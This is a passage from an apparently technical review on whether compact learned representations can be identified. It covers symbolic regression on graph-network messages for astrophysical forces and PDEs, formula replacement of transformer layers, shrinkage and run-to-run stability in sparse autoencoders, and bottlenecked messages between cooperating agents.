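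All the training data came from one simulation program, Gadget. The network and the formulas kept similar accuracy on halos from five other programs that compute gravity by different methods. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than a test within one simulation, because it makes it unlikely that the formulas depend on Gadget's numerical errors. For catalogues at the edge of the training range of halo masses, the formulas avoided some errors that the network made.

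The network failed on galaxy catalogues, and so did the formulas at first. Shao and colleagues then adjusted one constant, which sets the scale of the speeds, separately for each set of galaxy simulations. After they also excluded catalogues with too many or too few galaxies compared with the training data, the average error was about 9.4%. They chose the constant to improve predictions in simulations where Ω_m was known, so an astronomer with a catalogue of real galaxies would need another way to choose it. Shao and colleagues speculate that the equations reflect a fundamental relation between motion and matter density, but several different equations could pass the same tests.

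### Solar-system orbits with Newton's mechanics built in

In the review *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, Jespersen (2026) finds that, outside instrumentation, only one in six articles applies graph networks to measured data rather than just to simulations.

One exception is *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with the 2020 study of forces. It used the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA's HORIZONS system at 30-minute intervals, with thirty years of data for training and three more for validation. HORIZONS computes positions from models of gravity that astronomers have fitted to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements, so the data are measured only indirectly.

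The network computes one message for each of the 465 pairs of bodies. Its design includes much more physics than the earlier graph networks:

| Part of the model | How it is determined |
|---|---|
| Messages depend on the separation between bodies, not their absolute positions | built in |
| The two messages of a pair are equal and opposite (Newton's third law) | built in |
| Acceleration is the pooled message divided by the receiver's mass (Newton's second law) | built in |
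| Messages turn with the system when it rotates | encouraged by random rotations of the data |
| How the three-component message depends on separation and masses | learned |
| The mass of each body relative to the Sun | learned |

Here the node function can only divide by a mass, so, unlike the 2020 node function, it can't undo a linear map of the messages. If the messages were rotated or stretched, the predicted accelerations would be too, and the error would rise. The pooled message therefore has to be the net force itself, without the ambiguity that a bottleneck leaves. The design allows only three-component messages, and Lemos and colleagues describe no penalty on them. The built-in mechanics made the messages identifiable without any separate contribution from compactness.

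The learned force function had a mean squared relative error in acceleration of about 0.2% on the validation data, which corresponds to a typical error of around 4%. Lemos and colleagues ran PySR on 500 examples of its inputs and outputs. Of more than a hundred million candidate formulas, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravitation,

F = −G M₁M₂ r⃗ / r³,

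where r⃗ is the separation vector and r its length. The search had some help: it received r as a ready-made input and could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

Identifiability can fail for the masses even with this much built in. If two bodies pull on each other with equal and opposite forces, the ratio of their accelerations determines the ratio of their masses. But if a body is too light or too isolated to noticeably move anything else, its mass can't be inferred this way, because it cancels out of the body's own acceleration. The estimates were worst for such bodies, including Mercury and Venus, which have no moons, and small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid. Over ten training runs, the average error in mass was 9.1%.

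Lemos and colleagues then replaced the learned force function with Newton's formula and fitted the masses again. The average error fell to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits became as accurate as those from Newtonian gravity with the correct masses. The original network's orbits had drifted from the data within months. Finding the formula also improved the mass estimates, because an approximate force function can partly compensate for an error in a mass, which a fixed formula can't do.

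The study supports using symbolic regression on messages when most of the mechanics is already known. It doesn't test whether a bottleneck or an L1 penalty would make a network with a free node function learn the force from data like these.

Laboratory systems would often violate the assumptions in this design. In a dusty plasma, small charged grains float in an ionised gas, and ions streaming past one grain can make it affect the grain behind it more strongly than the reverse. A network that imposes equal and opposite messages could not represent such forces. In active matter, such as swimming bacteria, each particle also propels itself, so dividing the pooled message by a mass would not give its acceleration. For systems like these the node function must be more flexible, which again makes it unclear how messages relate to forces. Unlike astronomers, experimenters can add or remove particles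 and see whether the same message function still works, which would help to reveal offsets and messages that merely list the sender's properties.

### Equations for fields from noisy grids

Many physical laws describe fields instead of separate bodies. A partial differential equation (PDE) gives how a field, such as temperature, changes over time depending on how it varies in space. To represent the field as a graph, a researcher makes each grid point a node and connects it to its neighbours.

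Very narrow messages can be enough. In ordinary heat conduction, for example, the temperature at a point changes at a rate proportional to the sum of the differences between its neighbours' temperatures and its own, so the node function can compute this rate from messages that each contain one difference. One component is also enough for any linear equation for a single field, provided that the message function is given the direction of each neighbour, because the rate of change is then a weighted sum over neighbours.

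Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data*, typically limit messages to one or two components for this reason and to make symbolic regression easier. Their method first smooths the data and then trains a graph network, adding further noise during training. Finally, PySR searches for formulas for the message function and the node function. They tested it on simulated fields on a coarse grid of 32 × 32 points, with added noise of up to 10%. In two of their three systems, they compared it with PDE-Net 2.0, an older method that estimates spatial derivatives with small learned filters. These are the mean squared errors:

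| System | Noise | Narrow-message network | PDE-Net 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 0% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Wave | 0.1% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Wave | 0.2% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | diverged |
| Drifting, spreading pulse | 0% | 5.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.4 × 10⁻² |
| Drifting, spreading pulse | 0.5% | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.0 × 10⁻² |
| Drifting, spreading pulse | 1% | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.8 × 10⁴ |

PDE-Net 2.0 was more accurate on the wave with little or no noise, but it broke down as the noise increased. The new method remained stable, with errors of 0.078 for the wave and 0.014 for the pulse at 10% noise. The two methods differ in almost every respect, so the comparison can't show how much the narrow messages contributed.

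The formulas suggest that they contributed little. For the wave at 0.2% noise, the recovered node formula was

u = sin(3.1416x) sin(3.1416y) cos(3.1416t).

This matches the simulated wave almost perfectly, but it is one particular solution, not the wave equation. It depends only on position and time, which the node function receives as inputs, and contains no message. It would be wrong for a different starting shape. It also gives no information about how neighbouring points interact, although Chen and colleagues present recovering such solutions as a strength of the method.

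For the drifting pulse, the true equation contains the spatial derivatives uₓ and u_y with coefficients of −0.18 and −0.09. At 0.5% noise, the method found that each time step subtracts

0.004 (uₓ + 0.51u_y − u)

from the field. The ratio of the two derivatives is almost exactly right, and their coefficients match the true ones if a step lasts about 0.022 time units. (Chen and colleagues instead read 0.004 as the time step, which would make the drift more than five times too fast.) The last term makes the field grow on its own, which the true equation does not allow, and Chen and colleagues criticise PDE-Net 2.0 for a term of the same kind. This formula contains no message either. The node function receives estimates of the derivatives as inputs, and these already summarise the neighbouring values.

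The third system was a decaying vortex that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. These equations are difficult for local methods because the pressure at one point depends on the flow everywhere. But in this vortex, the pressure exactly cancels the effect of the fluid carrying itself along, leaving only a steady decay in which each velocity is multiplied by about 0.99005 per time step, regardless of the velocities around it. At 0.1% noise, the method recovered this factor to within six parts in a million for one velocity component, with only a small correction from the messages. Without noise, the node formulas did not depend on the messages.

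Chen and colleagues acknowledge that messages this narrow may miss "subtle but important coupled physical effects" in more complex systems. Their three systems did not test this, because each contained a single solution that the node function could largely predict without messages. Training on many different starting fields, and withholding positions, times and ready-made derivatives from the node function, would force it to get information about neighbours from the messages.

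## The same constraints in language models and communicating agents

The force experiments are easy to judge because a force has a known number of components, forces add, and the simulation supplies the true force for comparison. Researchers constrain language models and communicating agents in much the same ways, but these systems lack some or all of those advantages. A compact representation may still save memory or bandwidth, but there is less reason to expect it to match any particular quantity.

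### Replacing transformer layers with formulas

A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), with multilayer networks that process each token's vector separately. Tan and colleagues tried to replace these multilayer networks with formulas in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 28 of them. Each network expands a vector of 1,536 components to 8,960, then reduces it to 1,536 again.

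A symbolic search over 1,536 variables would be infeasible, so they first compressed each layer's inputs and outputs with principal component analysis, keeping the 32 directions in which the inputs vary most and the 8 in which the outputs vary most. PySR then searched for eight formulas per layer, one for each output direction, using 6,000 examples.

The graph networks trained with the bottleneck in place, so the message function could learn to put the force into two components. Here the compression came after training, so the model could not learn to fit its computation into 32 numbers. Principal component analysis also keeps the directions that vary most, which may not be the ones that later layers depend on.

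Tan and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to the next token. The unmodified model scored about 10.8 on text from Wikipedia, which is as uncertain as a choice among 11 equally likely tokens. They compared the formulas with two controls. One compressed the inputs and outputs in the same way but still ran the original layer in between, and the other skipped the layer. These are the increases in perplexity:

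| Layers changed | Compression and formulas | Compression only | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.7 | 58.7 | 40.8 |

Replacing up to three layers with formulas raised perplexity no more than compressing them alone did. Tan and colleagues conclude that the compression causes most of the increase and the formulas add little. Tests on single layers mostly support this, since the two increases are within 10% of each other for 25 of the 28 layers. For the second layer, however, compression raised perplexity by 4.8, while replacement with formulas raised it by 1,982.

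However, the damage is also similar in the two cases because both come close to the damage from skipping the layer entirely. For one layer, the formulas avoid only about a fifth of the damage from skipping it. Even that improvement may not come from anything the formulas compute. Principal component analysis subtracts the average output before compressing and adds it back afterwards, so eight formulas that always returned zero would still supply the layer's average output. A control that replaced the layer with this constant would show how much the formulas contribute, but the study doesn't include one.

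With more layers changed, the formulas do better than the compressed originals, and from seven layers on, the compressed originals do worse than skipping the layers. The original layers may work poorly on reconstructed inputs unlike any in their training, while short formulas may respond more smoothly. Compression can't fully explain the loss in that range, because the two conditions use the same compression but their losses differ widely.

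Replacing one layer saved 158 MB of memory and made the model 2.4% faster. Tan and colleagues write that the versions with one to seven layers replaced lie on the Pareto front of comparable models, meaning that no other model is both faster and more accurate. Their own measurements support this only up to four layers. With five replaced, the model has a perplexity of 14.21 and processes 5,302 tokens per second, while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has the same perplexity and processes 6,048. (Perplexities of models that split text into different tokens aren't strictly comparable anyway.)

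The correct dimension is unknown in this experiment, and Tan and colleagues chose the widths of 32 and 8 by testing how perplexity changed in three layers. Nobody knows what quantity a given layer should compute either, so no fit like the one between messages and forces is possible. A transformer does add each layer's output to a running total, but the layers compute different functions and later layers use the total in nonlinear ways, so the additivity premise of the proof from summation doesn't hold. The formulas approximate part of the network with less computation, and the study does not interpret them.

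### Shrinkage in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder makes a representation wider instead of narrower. It takes a hidden vector h from a language model and computes

z = σ(Wh + b) and ĥ = Dz + b′,

where z has many more components than h and σ is a function, such as a ReLU, that sets many of them to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping most components of z at zero for any one input. Each component of z, together with the column of D that it multiplies, is called a feature. Single components of h often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each feature will respond to only one, such as comparative adjectives.

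The original method adds an L1 penalty on z to the squared reconstruction error. The graph networks could in principle reduce such a penalty by shrinking their messages and increasing the weights applied to them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that the usual training recipe prevents this by fixing the length of every column of D at 1. An activation then can't shrink without making the reconstruction worse.

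It shrinks all the same. Suppose only one feature is active, its true activation is g, and the penalty has weight c. The autoencoder minimises

(g − z)² + cz,

which is smallest at z = g − c/2. With c = 0.2, a true activation of 1 becomes 0.9, and one of 0.08 becomes zero. If the squared error is averaged over the d components of h instead of summed, the penalty weighs d times as much, and the result is g − cd/2. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) gives this second form and credits it to Wright and Sharkey. The force networks largely avoid this bias because their prediction error is an absolute value instead of a square.

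To measure shrinkage, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) keeps the set of active features fixed and adjusts their strengths to improve the reconstruction. The strengths rose on average in autoencoders with an L1 penalty but not in TopK autoencoders, which have no penalty and instead keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds that reconstructions shrink further as the L1 weight grows.

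The bias is easiest to see when the true features are known. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to compress 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 well and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 features on the 8-dimensional vectors. With about four features active per input, readjusting the feature strengths raised them by 22.5% in the L1 autoencoder and closed 91% of its reconstruction gap. In the TopK autoencoder, the same readjustment changed them by only 0.05%.

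### Better reconstruction, worse features

Bal also varied the sparsity and counted a true feature as found if some column of D pointed in nearly the same or the opposite direction (a cosine of at least 0.90, ignoring sign):

| Autoencoder | Features active per input | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 true features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, weakest penalty | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, strongest penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
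| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The autoencoders that reconstructed best found the fewest true features. Each true feature is present in only 5% of the inputs, and a typical input contains one or two. An autoencoder that can use thirteen features can build the same vector in many ways, and little favors the true one. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the features are right, much as low prediction error was for messages. With about four features active, TopK reconstructed better and found more true features than L1, but with about thirteen it found no more true features than L1 did. These results come from one small artificial network, with three training runs per setting.

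A matching direction also doesn't guarantee that a learned feature becomes active when the true feature is present. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matched features never did, and in a badly trained one, 17 never did. In the well-trained case, the small network had stored pairs of features as opposite directions along one line. A single column of D matches both features in a pair if the sign is ignored, but it responds to only one of them because activations can't be negative.

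### Whether a second run finds the same features

Real language models have no list of true features to check against, so researchers test whether independent training runs learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and received the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

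Because features have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature of one run with a feature of the other to maximize the average similarity. They paired the features once by the columns of D and once by the weights in W that detect each feature. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The runs shared 42% of their features by this test. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, runs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Even with nine runs on the small model, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

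The overlap fell when the autoencoder had more features or kept more of them active, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the hidden vectors in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the disagreement more closely by training 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature they estimated the chance that a new run would contain a column of D within a cosine of 0.7. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. They also compared types of autoencoder, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature:

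| Autoencoder | Features active per token | Variance explained | Found in at least 95% of runs | Found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off in which L1 is more repeatable but reconstructs worse at similar sparsity. The autoencoders in the second and third rows explain almost the same variance, and L1 is still clearly more repeatable, though it needs nearly three times as many active features. Poorer reconstruction therefore doesn't seem to be the whole reason for its repeatability. Repeatable activations can still be wrong, however, because every L1 run would underestimate them in the same way.

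More data reduces the disagreement without removing it. In the TopK autoencoders, the share of features found in almost no other run levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens of training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on little data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's criterion. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, raising the training data from 5 to 50 million tokens increased the share of matched features from 28% to 47% for L1 autoencoders. For BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of features active, the share rose from 2% to 29%. The reconstructions were already close to the reference at 25 million tokens. (The two types may not have been equally sparse. With the weakest penalty, one L1 autoencoder left about 1,300 features active, while the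 BatchTopK ones kept 80 or 160.)

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an autoencoder trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same features as the data grow. The proof assumes identifiability, meaning that all the best solutions contain the same features, so it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders are identifiable. The sparsity theorems discussed earlier do prove identifiability, but they require additional structure, such as an order in time, labelled tasks or distinct footprints.

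### The leftover rotation again

Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 that two runs can produce different individual features that span nearly the same space. The directions that best summarised one run's unstable features described another run's unstable features almost as well.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly in every run, but a feature they learned for the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. The plane was recoverable, but the choice of directions within it varied with the random start. This resembles a message that equals the force only up to a rotation. For forces, a researcher can use the simulation's axes, but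 there is no reference outside the language model for identifying the real directions in such a plane. They caution that this need not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

The unstable features also matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues compared switching off a number of stable features with switching off four times as many unstable ones, since unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. So even when a low share of features match, there can be fairly good agreement about what matters most to the model.

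The reported share also depends on which features researchers count. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, treats a feature as alive only if its detecting weights and its column of D point in roughly similar directions. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that often fewer than half of the features recur across seeds, and recommends reporting this stability alongside the reconstruction loss.

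### Readable features that do not recur

A feature can have a clear meaning even if another run would not find it. A common test of meaning is to have a language model describe a feature from texts that activate it, then score the description by how well it predicts which other texts activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose found that shared features scored higher on average, but many features found in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1. Its closest match in the other run responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.27.

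A stronger warning comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few features recurred across runs, yet some descriptions of features still scored highly. A description can be accurate because the feature reacts to particular words in the input, and information about those words reaches the hidden vectors even in an untrained network.

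Ghosh and colleagues found that training on more data made features more reproducible but did not consistently improve their descriptions. Training on unusually diverse hidden vectors improved the descriptions in 79% of comparisons with random selection, but generally made the reconstructions worse.

Sparse autoencoders keep only the sum from the conditions in the force case. Forces add physically, but a sparse autoencoder adds up features because it is designed to. The researcher chooses the number of features, and choosing more lowers the agreement between runs. Outside artificial examples such as Bal's, there is also no true variable to compare the features with, so repeatability across runs is used as a partial substitute. It can expose features that depend on the random initialization, but not errors that every run shares.

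### Messages between agents under a KL penalty

*Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* (Wang, He et al., 2019) trains agents to cooperate and to learn what to tell one another, using almost the same KL penalty as the graph networks. The penalty limits how much information a message carries about the sender's observations. Another network, the scheduler, collects the messages, weights them and passes a combined message to each agent.

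In one task, agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. Agents trained with the penalty learned faster than those trained with competing methods, and ended with about the same reward as agents with unrestricted messages. A prior with variance 1 worked best. Smaller and larger variances did worse, and so did a penalty weight that was too high or too low. Wang and colleagues explain that strong compression loses useful information, while weak compression leaves redundant information that slows learning. In the force simulations, by contrast, the KL weight was always 1.

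In another task, four slow predators chased two faster prey. Wang and colleagues restricted some teams further after training by reducing the variance of their messages. They published the score of each team of predators against six teams of prey, and averaging over the prey gives:

| Predators | Variance of the prior in training | Limit on variance in use | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 1 | none added | 42.4 |
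| KL penalty | 5 | 1 | 26.6 |
| KL penalty | 10 | 1 | 21.4 |
| KL penalty | 10 | 5 | 27.5 |
| No penalty | – | 1 | 32.9 |
| No penalty | – | 5 | 25.6 |

(The first row assumes that the version without a label used the standard prior. The published caption also gives the tighter limit as 5, which is presumably a misprint.)

Predators that trained with narrow messages did best. Those that trained with wider messages and had them cut afterwards did worse, and under the tighter limit they did worse than predators trained without any penalty. This suggests that a constraint helps most when it is present during training, and the compressed transformer layers were trained without one. But the unpenalised predators scored higher under the tighter limit than under the looser one, so chance differences between runs may be large. Penalised prey held up slightly better than unpenalised prey under the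 same limits.

Variance is also an imperfect measure of message size. Halving a message's values cuts its variance to a quarter but loses no information unless something then rounds the values or adds noise. Wang and colleagues' derivation assumes rounding to a fixed step, which makes variance a meaningful measure. But if the limit in their experiments only rescaled the messages, some of the loss may have come from receivers that had not been trained on the new scale.

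### Whether people can understand the messages

Higher rewards don't show that a person could read the messages. Wang and colleagues contrast their continuous messages with the discrete, human-interpretable symbols used in other work, and judge their own method by reward and speed of learning. In their simulations, though, a researcher could fit the messages to known quantities, such as the sender's position or the landmark it is heading for. A good fit would reveal part of the content. But the messages could still be meaningful if the fit were poor, because the agents may be sending a useful combination of quantities that nobody thought to test.

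*Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022) comes closer to human language. It trains agents to balance how useful a message is for the task, how informative it is about what the sender sees, and how complex it is. In some experiments, agents communicate about colours. Human languages also divide colours into named categories, so the agents' categories can be compared with human ones, which navigation doesn't allow. However, agents could divide colours much as people do and still use signals that nobody understands without a dictionary. Testing that would require having people interpret or send the signals and measuring how well the task goes.

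*Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) combines an information penalty with vector quantization, which replaces each message with the nearest entry in a fixed-size learned list. Agents succeeded in 38.75% of attempts, compared with 13.75% without communication. The messages therefore helped, but measuring the effect of compression would require a comparison with uncompressed messages. A short list of possible messages should be easier to study than a continuous vector, because a researcher can collect the situations in which agents send each entry. The success rate doesn't measure whether those situations have anything recognisable in common.

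All three conditions of the force case are weak or absent for these agents. No law determines how many components a message needs. Wang and colleagues' scheduler weights and combines messages, but the weights can change with the situation, and the reward is not a sum of the senders' separate contributions. There is no single true message, because agents can learn many different codes that work equally well. Even a code that is perfectly repeatable for one team may be useless to another, which a researcher could check by pairing senders and receivers from separate training runs.
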